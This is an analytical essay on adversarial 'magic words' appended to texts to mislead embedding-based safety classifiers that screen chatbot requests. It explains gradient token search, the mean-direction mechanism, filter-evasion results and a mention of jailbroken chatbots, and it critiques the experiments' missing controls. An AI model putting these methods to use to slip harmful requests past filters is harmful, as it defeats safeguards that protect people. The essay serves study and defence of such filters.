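# Transferability of adversarial token sequences across text embedding models and languages

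## Embedding models, the classifiers built on them, and adversarial tokens

A text embedding model is a neural network that maps a text of any length to a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Training arranges the vectors so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. Search engines compare the vector of a query with the vectors of stored passages. Developers also use the vectors as input for classifiers, which *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls semantic encoding. For example, a developer labels some texts harmful and others harmless, computes a vector for each, and fits a small statistical model that separates the two groups. Many small classifiers can use the same vectors, so the embedding model, which requires most of the computation, only has to process each text once.

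An adversarial token sequence is a short string of words or word pieces added to a text to make a model err. It is universal if it works on almost any text. Finding such a sequence by gradient search requires access to the model's weights. A sequence transfers if it is found on one model, the source, and also causes errors in another model, the target, that was not used in the search. If sequences transfer, an attacker can search on a small public model and use the result against a system whose weights are private.

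### From a sentence to a decision

In *Sentence-T5*, Ni, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2021) built an embedding model from Google's T5 language model. The model converts a sentence, such as "The parcel arrived two days late", into a vector.

An embedding model first runs text through a tokenizer, a fixed program that splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a closed list. T5's list has 32,000 entries, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Common words are usually single tokens, and rare ones are split into pieces. The model then looks up each token's vector, which is one row of a large table. At this stage, "late" has the same vector in every sentence.

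The token vectors go into a transformer, a stack of layers that repeatedly mixes information between positions through an operation called attention. The output vector at the position of "late" therefore also depends on the words about the parcel and the two days. Pooling then reduces the many output vectors to one. Ni and colleagues average them. Before any further training, averaging gave a mean accuracy of 88.96% over seven classification tasks, against 83.38% when they kept only the first token's output. Finally, a matrix multiplication sets the vector's dimension, and normalisation divides the vector by its length. The resulting vector has length 1 and, in the smallest version of the model, contains 768 numbers.

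When a model averages its token outputs, an inserted token directly affects the result. Its output makes up 1/11 of the average in a sentence that had ten tokens, but only 1/501 in a document that had 500. The token can affect the average beyond this share only by changing the outputs at other positions through attention.

The classifier is often a logistic regression, which is also what Ni and colleagues trained on their vectors in those seven tasks. It holds one weight per dimension, w, and a constant b, and turns the embedding x into a probability:

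p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The dot product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In two dimensions, let w = (4, −2) and b = 0. A text at x = (0.8, 0.6) has w·x = 2, so the classifier gives it a 0.88 probability of being harmful. If added tokens move the text to (0, 1), w·x becomes −2 and the probability falls to 0.12. The tokens have moved the vector across the classifier's flat boundary without changing the classifier itself.

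### Cosine similarity and what training rewards

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, with 0 for perpendicular vectors. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product. The two positions in the example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

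Embedding models learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. The usual training objective is a contrastive loss known as InfoNCE. For a text x, its partner y⁺ and a set of unrelated texts y⁻, it is

loss = −log [ e^(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( e^(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(s(x, y⁻)/τ) ) ]

where s is normally the cosine similarity and τ, the temperature, is a small constant that sharpens differences. The loss falls when the true partner is more similar to x than the others are. With cosine similarity as s, only angles enter into it, which matters for transfer.

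The mean embedding is the average of a model's vectors over many texts. Its length, the mean norm, is 0 if the vectors spread evenly around the origin and 1 if they are all identical. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71. Scaling the mean embedding to length 1 gives the mean direction. Because the dot product is linear, a text's average similarity to a collection equals its dot product with the collection's mean embedding. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) uses this equality to replace a batch of queries with its mean. Together with batch processing, this cut the search for one adversarial passage from four hours to 15 minutes.

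### Encoders, T5 encoders and converted language models

The embedding models in the transfer experiments come from three families.

BERT-style encoders learn language by predicting hidden words, and their attention runs in both directions, so every position can draw on the whole text. A typical small one is nomic-embed-text-v1, which has 137 million parameters (Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues, 2024, *Nomic Embed*) and uses the tokenizer of the original "uncased" BERT, which ignores capital letters. T5 encoders are closely related. The full T5 model has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output, but the most common form of Sentence-T5 keeps only the encoder. The smallest Sentence-T5 encoder has 110 million parameters.

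The third family starts from decoder language models, which generate text one token at a time. Their attention is causal, meaning that no position can draw on later ones, so only the last position has access to the full text. In *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore append an end-of-text token to the input of Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and use the final-layer vector at that token as the embedding. The resulting model, E5-Mistral, needed fewer than 1,000 steps of contrastive training and outputs 4,096 numbers per text.

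Other conversions remove the restriction. *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) describes a model based on Qwen2.5-7B that uses bidirectional attention and averages over all positions to produce the embedding. *LLM2Vec* (2024) found that averaging beats the end-of-text vector even with causal attention. An inserted token can therefore contribute directly to the average in one embedding model with 7 billion parameters, while in another of the same size it can affect the embedding only through its influence on the last position.

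A small T5 encoder and E5-Mistral differ in much more than architecture. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) trained encoders and decoders of equal size with the same tokenizer, data and procedure. At half a billion parameters in Japanese, the encoder averaged 62.07 points on a standard benchmark and the matched decoder 57.13. A decoder already pre-trained on about 10 trillion tokens reached 62.81. This suggests that the strength of decoder-based embeddings comes largely from pre-training, though the comparison left some internal design differences uncontrolled. A transfer test between off-the-shelf models varies size, pre-training text, tokenizer and pooling all at once. A sequence that transfers has survived all these changes, but a failure is much harder to attribute to any one of them.

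### AUC, with a value below one half

AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful text a higher score than a random harmless one. It measures how well the classifier separates the two kinds of text without depending on the alarm threshold, as most experiments require.

Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless text, the harmful text scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. If someone then adds tokens to the harmful texts only, and their scores drop to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in only three pairs. The AUC falls to 3/9, or 0.33, which means the classifier now tends to rank harmful texts as safer than harmless ones.

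An AUC of 0.33 is worse than 0.5 for anyone relying on the classifier, but the scores still carry information, because reversing them would give an AUC of 0.67. At 0.5, the ranking is no better than guessing, and reversing it doesn't help.

The effect on AUC also depends on which texts receive the tokens. If the tokens halved all six original scores, the order would not change, so the AUC would stay at 0.89. But a filter with a threshold of 0.5, which caught two of the three harmful texts before, would now catch none. A transfer result reported in AUC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the harmless texts also received the tokens.

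### Gradient search

Trying every possible token in every position is infeasible for any sequence longer than a token or two. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the shortcut that most later searches build on. It attacked classifiers that process text letter by letter, using derivatives to estimate how each possible swap would change the classifier's error. One forward and one backward pass through the network give estimates for all swaps, whereas testing each swap directly would require a separate run of the network.

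For models that work with tokens, the calculation is short. Let f be the quantity the attacker wants to increase, e the vector of the token now in place, and g the gradient of f at e, meaning the list of slopes of f along each dimension. Swapping in a token t′ with vector e′ changes f by approximately

f(e′) − f(e) ≈ (e′ − e)·g

The term e·g is the same for every candidate, so e′·g alone determines their ranking. Multiplying the token table by the gradient once gives this value for every token in the vocabulary.

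An example with a three-token vocabulary shows both the method and its weakness. Suppose "the" has the vector (1, 0), "lamp" has (0, 1) and "river" has (−1, 1). The current token is "the", and the network computes f(x, y) = y − x². At (1, 0), f is −1 and its gradient is (−2, 1).

| Token | Vector | Dot product with gradient | Estimated gain | True value of f | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
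| the (in place) | (1, 0) | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| lamp | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| river | (−1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The estimate ranks "river" first, but "lamp" is the better swap. The gradient describes the slope at the starting point, and "river" is so far away that the curve bends back before reaching it. Real token vectors are also far apart, with no tokens in between. Searches therefore use the formula to shortlist candidates, then run the model on them. Li and colleagues shortlist 100 candidates, test each one, and keep the best if it improves on the current token. They repeat this up to 5,000 times for a passage of 50 tokens.

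Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted the method to find sequences that work on any input. They start with a neutral filler word repeated a few times, put it in front of every text in a batch, and average the gradient over the batch before ranking replacements, so a replacement has to help on the batch as a whole. One word found this way cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 46%. Three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten words to 13%.

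An attacker targeting an embedding-based classifier can optimise either the classifier's output or the embeddings themselves. In the first case, the gradient runs from the output back through the logistic regression, normalisation, pooling and transformer to the token vectors. In the second, the search uses no classifier and can, for example, push all texts toward one chosen direction in embedding space. Sequences from the two searches differ considerably in how likely they are to work on a second classifier.

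Adding any token to a text moves its vector a little, so a drop in AUC is evidence that a sequence is adversarial only if it exceeds the drop caused by control tokens. These are ordinary tokens, added in the same number and in the same place as the sequence.

### Why transfer is not obvious

The search produces a list of token numbers for one model. What reaches the target is text.

Adversarial tokens may change when they are written out as text and re-tokenised, even with the source model's own tokenizer. In an example from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), by Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, the search chose the pieces "jui-" and "cy", but the same tokenizer splits the resulting word "juicy" into "juic-" and "y". Guo and colleagues found such mismatches in about 2% of tokens, with little effect on the attack, and computed all their accuracies after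 re-tokenising. Mismatches are more common with a different tokenizer. Qwen2, a family of decoder models on which several embedding models build, has 151,643 regular tokens according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), nearly five times as many as T5. A single T5 token can become several Qwen2 tokens, or merge with its neighbour into one. An uncased BERT tokenizer also removes any differences in capitalisation.

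A direction that ruins a classifier in one model's embedding space cannot be copied into another's, because the output dimensions of different models have no common meaning. Applying the same rotation to all of a model's output vectors leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so a contrastive loss built on cosine similarity gives no reason for dimension 17 of one model to correspond to dimension 17 of another. Two embedding models that start from the same pre-trained checkpoint may be an exception. Models also often differ in their number of dimensions. Sentence-T5's smallest version has 768, E5-Mistral has 4,096, and GTE-Qwen2-7B, another converted decoder in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, has 3,584.

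If a sequence transfers, the cause must be something the models share despite these differences. Training data is one possible cause. Nomic's model and E5-Mistral both trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. In earlier work, Wallace and colleagues searched for single words that mislead two classifiers of sentence pairs. On one class of pairs, the words hurt a third classifier, which was not used in the search, even more, lowering its accuracy by about 90 percentage points on average. All three classifiers had learned the same bad shortcut from the same dataset, and the harmful words matched biases already known in that dataset. Shared training data could explain transfer even if the models' internal spaces were not similar. If that explanation is right, transfer should be much weaker between models with different training data.

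### Four kinds of generalisation

The word "transfer" covers several claims in this literature. The table separates them by what changes after the search.

| Question | Embedding model | Classifier | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text | same | same | unseen, same language |
| New classifier | same | newly trained, perhaps for another task | unseen, same language |
| New embedding model | different | necessarily newly trained | unseen, same language |
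| New language | same or different | trained on the old language or the new one | another language |

An adversarial sequence is universal if it succeeds on new text. Wallace and colleagues test this by searching for sequences on one part of a dataset and measuring their success on another.

Whether a sequence also works on a new classifier depends on how it moves the vectors. In the two-dimensional example, the tokens moved a text from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1), which reversed the decision of the classifier with weights (4, −2). A second classifier on the same embeddings, with weights (2, 4), gives both positions a score of exactly 4, because the tokens moved the text parallel to the first classifier's weights and perpendicular to the second's. A sequence that moves all texts to nearly the same point affects every classifier on those embeddings, since almost no difference between the texts remains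 for a classifier to use.

Changing the embedding model always requires training a new classifier, because the old classifier's weights have no meaning in the new embedding space. If adversarial tokens then cause no harm, the result doesn't show which of the two changes stopped the effect. Finding out requires testing the tokens on a second classifier trained on the source model's embeddings.

Guo and colleagues separated the effect of changing the training data from that of also changing the model, though they used whole fine-tuned transformers and fitted their attacks to individual texts. Attacks built on a GPT-2 classifier trained on film reviews lowered the accuracy of a GPT-2 classifier trained on Yelp reviews from 97.8% to 22.1%. When the target was BERT instead, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 26.1%, so changing the model as well as the data weakened the attack only slightly. But they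 drew up to 1,000 variants for each text and stopped at the first one the target misclassified, which is a far easier test than applying one fixed sequence to every text with a single attempt.

A transfer test across languages can apply a classifier trained on English examples to Danish texts, or it can add tokens found in an English search to the inputs of a classifier trained on Danish examples. Tokenization also complicates the comparison. T5's vocabulary came from a mixture of ten parts English to one part each of German, French and Romanian. *Training a T5 Using Lab-sized Resources* (2022) reports that reusing it for Danish works but splits words excessively. A Danish sentence then has more tokens than its English counterpart, so under mean pooling each adversarial token has a smaller share in the average. This alone could weaken a sequence's effect, even if the model handles the two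 languages the same way. The classifier may also have a lower AUC on Danish before any tokens are added, so the drop has to be measured from the Danish baseline, with control tokens inserted into the same Danish texts.

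## Words found on small encoders, tested on classifiers over larger embedding models

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, ran the most direct test of transfer between embedding models. They searched for adversarial words on small encoders and appended words found on two of them, sentence-t5-base and nomic-embed-text-v1, to texts. They then checked how well classifiers built on three much larger models (GTE-Qwen2-7B, SFR-Embedding-Mistral and E5-Mistral) could still tell harmful texts from harmless ones. On GTE-Qwen2-7B, a word found on the T5 encoder weakened the classifier nearly as much as the best word found by searching GTE-Qwen2-7B itself. On E5-Mistral, one T5 word weakened the classifier seriously and another had fairly little effect.

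These targets differ from the T5 encoder in size, tokenizer and pre-training, and two of them also differ in pooling. E5-Mistral takes the vector from the last position, as does the sample code for Salesforce's *SFR-Embedding-Mistral*. It is hard to tell what a word that still works on these targets depends on, partly because the experiment changes all these factors at once.

### How the search worked

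Liang and colleagues call their finds "universal magic words" and look for two kinds. A positive word makes almost any two texts more similar. A negative word makes a text less similar to its own paraphrase. The search texts were Wikipedia entries, each paired with a simplified version. For a token t, appended r times to a text s, the two scores are

c⁺(t) = the highest value, over r from 1 to 16, of the average of cos(s + r·t, s′) over all pairs of texts s and s′

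c⁻(t) = the lowest value, over r from 1 to 16, of the average of cos(s + r·t, p), where p is the paraphrase of s

The cap of 16 is there to avoid distorting the text completely.

On sentence-t5-base, two ordinary texts have an average similarity of 0.71. The best positive word raised this to 0.79, a change of 2.5 standard deviations. The best negative word lowered the similarity of paraphrases from 0.96 to 0.89. On nomic-embed-text-v1, the top positive token raised average similarity from 0.36 to 0.45. That token is the marker that BERT-style tokenizers put at the start of every text, and another model's tokenizer would probably break its written form into ordinary characters. The best normal token raised average similarity to 0.42.

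Neither score involves a classifier or a harmful text, which makes the later results more impressive in one respect. The words that Wallace and colleagues found exploited a shortcut learned from a classifier's training data, which a search on Wikipedia entries without a classifier can't do. According to Liang and colleagues, positive words work by pulling every text toward the mean direction, a bias that Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) later studied in 38 models in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*.

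Liang and colleagues compared three ways of finding the words. The first scores each of the 32,100 tokens in the T5 vocabulary, which took 16 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The second embeds each token alone, repeated three to five times, and shortlists those whose vectors lie closest to the mean direction, which took 13 seconds. The third, a gradient search, sums the gradient over the texts and shortlists the tokens nearest to the point it indicates, which took 72 seconds.

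All three methods found the same single words. Both fast methods ranked the two best positive words among their first four candidates. Negative words were harder to find. The method without gradients ranked the two best 23rd and 1,690th, and the method with gradients ranked them 279th and 189th.

So gradient search did not change which single words came out. The 13-second method needs no model weights, only the vectors that an embedding service returns. Anyone who can buy vectors from the target model can therefore search on it directly, without relying on transfer. Transfer matters when an attacker can't query the target's embedding model at all, for instance because a company runs it privately behind a filter.

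Only the gradient-based method can search for sequences of several different tokens. On sentence-t5-base, the two-token positive sequences that Liang and colleagues list did worse than the best single words, with a similarity of 0.75 at most. Negative sequences did better, lowering the similarity of paraphrases to 0.85. But Liang and colleagues tested only single words for transfer, so their experiment does not show whether a sequence of different tokens still works on a larger model. Re-tokenising would probably disrupt such a sequence more than it would one common word.

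### The classifiers and their data

Liang and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on each embedding model: a logistic regression, a support vector machine (which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each group) and a neural network with two hidden layers. One set of classifiers screens users' messages to a chatbot, and another screens the chatbot's replies.

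The training data come from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for testing attacks on chatbots. It contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories of misuse, and 100 harmless requests on the same topics. For example, it pairs a request for a plan for a fake charity with a request to describe real businesses that misused donations. Chao and colleagues concede that some of the harmless requests are borderline. A separate set contains 300 labelled prompts with responses. Three experts labelled 200 of these, with about 95% agreement, and the other 100 are harmless examples from an existing collection.

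The task is hard because the harmful and harmless texts are matched by topic. Half the texts about fraud are harmless, so a classifier can't identify the harmful ones by topic alone. It has to rely on whatever smaller part of the vector reflects intent, and an appended word may mask a small difference more easily than a large one. A filter that separates bomb-making from cookery might be more robust, but the experiment didn't include one.

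The requests are also short. The fake-charity request, for example, has 14 words. If each word is one token, 16 repeats of a one-token word make up 16 of 30 tokens, or 53% of the text. If the target's tokenizer splits the repeated word into three pieces, the share rises to 77%. "Appending a word" therefore understates the heaviest version of this attack, in which most of the text is the attacker's. In models that take their vector from the last position, the repeats are also right next to that position. These tests don't show how one added word would affect a page-long document.

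With only 200 texts, chance can also affect the results, and Liang and colleagues do not say which texts they used for training and which for testing. A logistic regression on GTE-Qwen2-7B has 3,584 weights, enough to separate 200 training texts perfectly under almost any labelling. The AUC of 0.86 on clean texts must therefore come from texts the classifier had not seen, unless the training penalised large weights heavily. Holding out texts is good practice, but it leaves few for the test. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless test texts, an AUC near 0.6 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.08, by the usual approximation. With 20 of each, the margin is about 0.18.

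### Results on the three targets

The comparison is cleanest on GTE-Qwen2-7B, because Liang and colleagues also searched for words on that model. The table gives the AUCs of the classifiers that screen requests.

| Appended to the text | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Word found on sentence-t5-base | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
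| Best word found on GTE-Qwen2-7B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

Averaged over the three classifiers, the T5 word lowered the AUC by 0.30 and the target's own word lowered it by 0.33. The remaining gaps between the two words, 0.01 to 0.07, are too small to rank them on so few texts. The drops from the clean AUCs are too large to be due to chance, at least for the logistic regression and the neural network.

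The T5 word matches the word found by searching on GTE-Qwen2-7B itself, but both searches optimised similarity between texts, and the word that changes similarity most may not be the one that misleads a classifier most. A search aimed at the classifier's own output might have found a word with a result much worse than 0.60, so the table doesn't show how close either word comes to the worst possible one.

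The results on the two Mistral-based models are less even and appear to depend heavily on which word found on T5 is used. On E5-Mistral, one T5 word lowered the logistic regression's AUC from 0.95 to 0.63, while another lowered it only to 0.86. On SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the three classifiers had AUCs of 0.85, 0.88 and 0.87 with one T5 word, and 0.73, about 0.8 and 0.67 with another.

Salesforce built SFR-Embedding-Mistral by further training E5-Mistral, which itself started from Mistral-7B, so a word that harms one has a good chance of harming both for the same reason. As a test of how widely the effect holds, the experiment therefore has closer to two targets than three, one descended from Qwen2 and one from Mistral.

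The family connection also spoils the comparison on E5-Mistral. Liang and colleagues did not search for words on that model. They compared the T5 words with words from SFR-Embedding-Mistral, a close relative, so both sets were transferred. The bottom row of the table therefore has no equivalent for E5-Mistral.

Liang and colleagues also show conversations, in English and Chinese, in which commercial chatbots answered requests containing such words after refusing the same requests without them. These are individual cases and do not establish that the failure was in an embedding-based classifier.

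### Which texts received the word

Liang and colleagues do not say whether they also added the word to the harmless texts. They probably added it only to the harmful ones, since attackers have no reason to disguise harmless requests, and two of the results also suggest this.

Some of the AUCs are as low as 0.16. Suppose the classifier's scores for harmful and harmless texts each follow a bell curve, with equal spread. An AUC of 0.87 then means that the average harmful text scores 1.6 standard deviations above the average harmless one. If a word is added only to harmful texts and lowers their scores by three standard deviations, their average falls 1.4 below that of the harmless texts, and the AUC is 0.16. If the word is added to every text, the AUC stays at 0.87 when all scores fall by the same amount, and drifts toward 0.5 when the word makes all texts look alike. To bring the AUC down to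 0.16, the word would have to reverse the order, so that the more harmful a text looked before, the safer it looks afterwards. A neural network's curved boundary might produce that in some cases, but it would be much stranger than a simple shift.

The other result is that a further type of word, which Liang and colleagues chose because it makes texts less similar to all other texts, raised the classifiers' AUC. If such a word happened to push texts toward the harmful side, adding it only to harmful texts would widen the gap between the groups. There is no obvious reason why adding it to every text would make the groups easier to tell apart. Neither result proves which texts received the words, but insertion into harmful texts alone explains both without extra assumptions.

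If that reading is right, the vectors may still separate harmful from harmless texts even when the AUC is near 0.5. If a word moved all harmful texts to a single point in the embedding space, far from any normal text, they would all get the same score. The AUC would then equal the share of harmless texts scoring lower, which could be 0.43, 0.16 or any other value. Yet the vectors would separate the two groups perfectly, and a classifier trained on a few examples containing the word would catch every harmful text. The uneven results on GTE-Qwen2-7B, where the same word left the support vector machine at 0.69 and the neural network at 0.43, are consistent with this. All three classifiers use the same vectors and differ only in where they drew the boundary.

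The bell-curve assumption also allows a rough estimate of how many harmful requests an operator would catch. Suppose the operator sets the alarm threshold so that 10% of harmless requests trigger it, and attackers add the word only to harmful requests. The logistic regressions would then catch the following shares of harmful requests, which are illustrative calculations from the AUCs, not measurements by Liang and colleagues.

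| Target model | Appended word | AUC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Qwen2-7B | none | 0.86 | 60% |
| GTE-Qwen2-7B | T5 word | 0.59 | 17% |
| E5-Mistral | none | 0.95 | 85% |
| E5-Mistral | stronger T5 word | 0.63 | 21% |
| E5-Mistral | weaker T5 word | 0.86 | 60% |

Even the weaker word on E5-Mistral raises the share of harmful requests that get past the filter to 40%, from 15% without the word, although the AUC would look respectable on its own.

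### No control word

The most serious gap in the transfer experiment is the lack of a control token. The classifiers learned from short, well-formed requests. A request followed by 16 copies of any word is unlike anything in their training data, and they might rank most such texts as less harmful, whatever the word. In that case, the T5 search would have contributed little, and the result would not show transfer.

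Liang and colleagues' own failures are some evidence that the choice of word matters. The weaker T5 word lowered the AUC of the logistic regression on E5-Mistral by 0.09, and the stronger one lowered it by 0.32. If appending any word at all caused most of the drop, the two figures should be closer. Some words even raised the AUC, so adding a word does not always hurt. The stronger word therefore probably has some effect specific to it.

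That still falls short of a control. Words can differ in how many times they are repeated and in how many pieces the target's tokenizer splits them into, so the weaker word may just have taken up less of the text. All these words also came from some kind of search. Random words of matched length would show the normal range. If a typical random word lowered the logistic regression's score on GTE-Qwen2-7B from 0.86 to 0.80, then 0.59 would be remarkable. If it lowered the score to 0.65, most of the drop would be what any clumsy addition causes.

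### How the reported words were chosen

Liang and colleagues conclude that some of the words transfer. The strength of this claim depends on how many words they tried, which they don't report. They also don't explain how they chose the words in the transfer tables, nearly all of which are missing from their list of the best words for each source model. One would expect a test of transfer to try the source model's strongest words on the target, but they apparently chose these words on some other basis.

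They may have tried many words from the T5 search on the targets and reported those that worked. Even then, luck alone could not explain the main results. With 20 harmful and 20 harmless test texts, the luckiest of 20 useless words would show an AUC only about 0.1 below its true value, while the drops on GTE-Qwen2-7B range from 0.19 to 0.44. But words differ in their real effects, and picking those that lower the target's AUC most is itself a search on the target. The T5 search would have supplied only a shortlist, so the result would not fully count as transfer.

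This distinction is less reassuring for the operator of a filter. If one shortlisted word in ten works, an attacker who can see whether a message gets through needs about ten attempts on average. There is no reported figure for how much better the T5 shortlist is than words drawn at random from the dictionary. Testing, say, the top 50 words from the T5 search and 50 random words on the same target, and reporting all 100 AUCs, would supply both this figure and the missing control.

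### Why a word might work on both models

Liang and colleagues suggest that such words exist because training rarely updates the vectors of rare tokens. These vectors stay near their random starting points, and a few happen to lie where they do harm. This fits some of their results on sentence-t5-base, where the strongest words include Romanian ones, since Romanian is a small part of T5's training text. But it doesn't easily explain transfer. A token that is harmful because of its random starting point in T5 should be harmless in a model with a different vocabulary and different random starting values. If the words do transfer, at least some of them must work for another reason.

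A simpler explanation is that the words transfer because of their meaning. Two of the strongest negative words on nomic-embed-text-v1 are grammatical terms. Any model that represents English well may place a request followed by many copies of a grammatical term closer to texts about grammar, which are rarely harmful. The word would then have a similar effect on two models because both represent its meaning similarly. If so, close synonyms of a word that transfers should do similar damage on the target model, even if the search on the source model never ranked them highly, whereas synonyms of a word whose effect is left over from random initialisation should do no damage. Liang and colleagues did not run this comparison, which would require only a thesaurus and the classifiers they had already trained.

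## The mean direction of embeddings and what removing it does

A word can have the same effect on every text only if a single change to the embedding works against all of them. Liang and colleagues think this change is a move toward the mean direction. Most embedding models place their vectors in a band around the mean direction instead of spreading them evenly around the origin, so a text that moves closer to the mean direction becomes more similar to most other texts.

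This account suggests a simple remedy, removing the mean from each vector before passing it to the classifier. The arithmetic behind both is easy to check, and it supports only part of what Liang and colleagues conclude.

### Average similarity and the mean norm

Take N texts with vectors e₁ to e_N, all of length 1, and let μ be their mean embedding. Because the dot product is linear, the average similarity over all pairs is

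average of eᵢ·eⱼ = (1/N Σ eᵢ)·(1/N Σ eⱼ) = μ·μ = ‖μ‖²

The average similarity of two texts is therefore the squared norm of the mean embedding. This average includes each text paired with itself, but with 1,000 texts, those are only one in 1,000 of the pairs.

Two separate sets of measurements, which have four models in common, confirm this. Ren and colleagues computed mean norms from 100,000 sentences of English Wikipedia, and Liang and colleagues measured average similarities on a different collection of Wikipedia entries.

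| Model | Mean norm | Mean norm squared | Measured average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Only the gap for Jina's model is more than rounding can explain, and the difference in texts could easily account for it.

Training barely penalizes such a large mean, because the InfoNCE loss depends only on differences between similarities. If every similarity rises by k, every exponential in the loss grows by a factor of e^(k/τ), which cancels. A model that gives unrelated texts a similarity of 0.71 can therefore reach the same loss as one that gives them 0, as long as the true partner's similarity is higher by the same margin.

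### How far one word moves a text

A text's average similarity to the collection is its dot product with μ, which equals the norm of μ times the text's cosine with the mean direction. On sentence-t5-base, the norm of μ is 0.84 and ordinary texts have an average similarity of 0.71, so their average cosine with the mean direction is 0.71/0.84, or about 0.84. The best positive word raised the average similarity to 0.79 and the average cosine to 0.94, which reduced the typical angle to the mean direction from about 33 degrees to 20.

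Liang and colleagues' formula equates average similarity with the cosine to the mean direction, leaving out the factor of 0.84. This doesn't change the ranking of the words, but it understates how close the texts come to the mean direction. Because of this factor, a word that moved every text exactly onto the mean direction would raise the average similarity only to 0.84, so the best word achieves about 60% of the largest possible rise. If both texts in a pair contain that word, their average similarity is at least 0.94², or 0.88.

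A large mean does not guarantee that such a word exists. The BERT-style encoder e5-base-v2 has nearly the same mean norm as the T5 encoder, but its best positive token raised the average similarity only from 0.69 to 0.71. This raises the cosine with the mean direction from 0.83 to about 0.85, a fifth of the change on T5.

### A proposition that is weaker than simple averaging

Liang and colleagues also prove that a strong enough positive word must push texts toward the mean direction. Suppose a word w satisfies cos(s + w, s′) ≥ c for every pair of texts s and s′. Their proposition then guarantees

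cos(s + w, mean direction) ≥ √(1 − tan²θ), where cos θ = c

Since tan²θ = 1/c² − 1, the right-hand side is √(2 − 1/c²), which is 0.63 for c = 0.79. Ordinary T5 texts already have an average cosine of 0.84 with no word added, so the guarantee is uninformative for the words they found. The bound would exceed 0.84 only if c were above 0.88. The proposition also requires a minimum over all pairs, which must be lower than 0.79 because 0.79 is an average.

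Averaging gives a better bound from the same assumption. If the similarity is at least c for every s′, then the dot product of the shifted text with μ is at least c, and its cosine with the mean direction is at least c/‖μ‖, which is 0.94 for c = 0.79. This bound is never weaker than the proposition's, because c² ≥ 2 − 1/c² rearranges to (c² − 1)² ≥ 0, which is always true, and dividing by a mean norm of at most 1 cannot lower the bound.

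The averaging argument makes the claim less surprising, though, because a positive word is defined as one that raises average similarity, which is the same as moving texts toward the mean direction. Experiments still need to show that such words exist in a given model and that this movement is what misleads the classifier.

### From the mean direction to a wrong decision

According to Liang and colleagues, the second point holds because training texts occupy only the narrow band around the mean direction. When a word pushes a text out of that band, the classifier has no nearby examples to learn from.

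One way the word can affect a logistic regression is by moving embeddings toward their mean direction, which shrinks the differences between texts. When the cosine with the mean direction is 0.84, an embedding of length 1 has a component of 0.54 perpendicular to the mean, since 0.84² + 0.54² = 1. At a cosine of 0.94, that component is only 0.34. Texts differ mostly in this perpendicular component, so the word shrinks the differences between them by more than a third.

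Shrinking alone is not enough to reverse a decision. Suppose only the part of the embedding perpendicular to the mean contributes to a harmful text's score. If it contributes 2, the classifier gives a 0.88 probability that the text is harmful. If shrinking reduces the contribution to 1.26, the probability falls to 0.78, but the text still ranks above the harmless ones.

The other effect comes from the classifier's weight along the mean direction. Nearly all training texts have a component of about 0.84 there, so the constant b can cancel the contribution of a large weight. For example, a weight of −20 and a constant of 16.8 cancel at 0.84, so on ordinary texts the classifier behaves as if both were zero. At 0.94, they contribute −2. Adding the shrunken 1.26 gives −0.74, which lowers the probability to 0.32.

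This second effect fits one result from Liang and colleagues' experiments, in which the words that raised the AUC were those that push texts away from the mean direction. On the T5 encoder, the strongest of these words lowered the average similarity to 0.67, and therefore the cosine with the mean direction to about 0.80. With the weight in the example, that would add 0.8 to a harmful text's score. But logistic regressions usually penalise large weights, which would keep this weight small unless harmful and harmless texts differ slightly along the mean. Checking the weight in the trained classifiers would show how much this effect matters.

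### Are the words rare tokens?

The gradient search computes the ideal token vector, which would move texts furthest toward the mean direction if appended to them. On the T5 encoder, Liang and colleagues found real tokens close to this ideal, although real tokens are scattered points and there is no obvious reason why any should lie near it.

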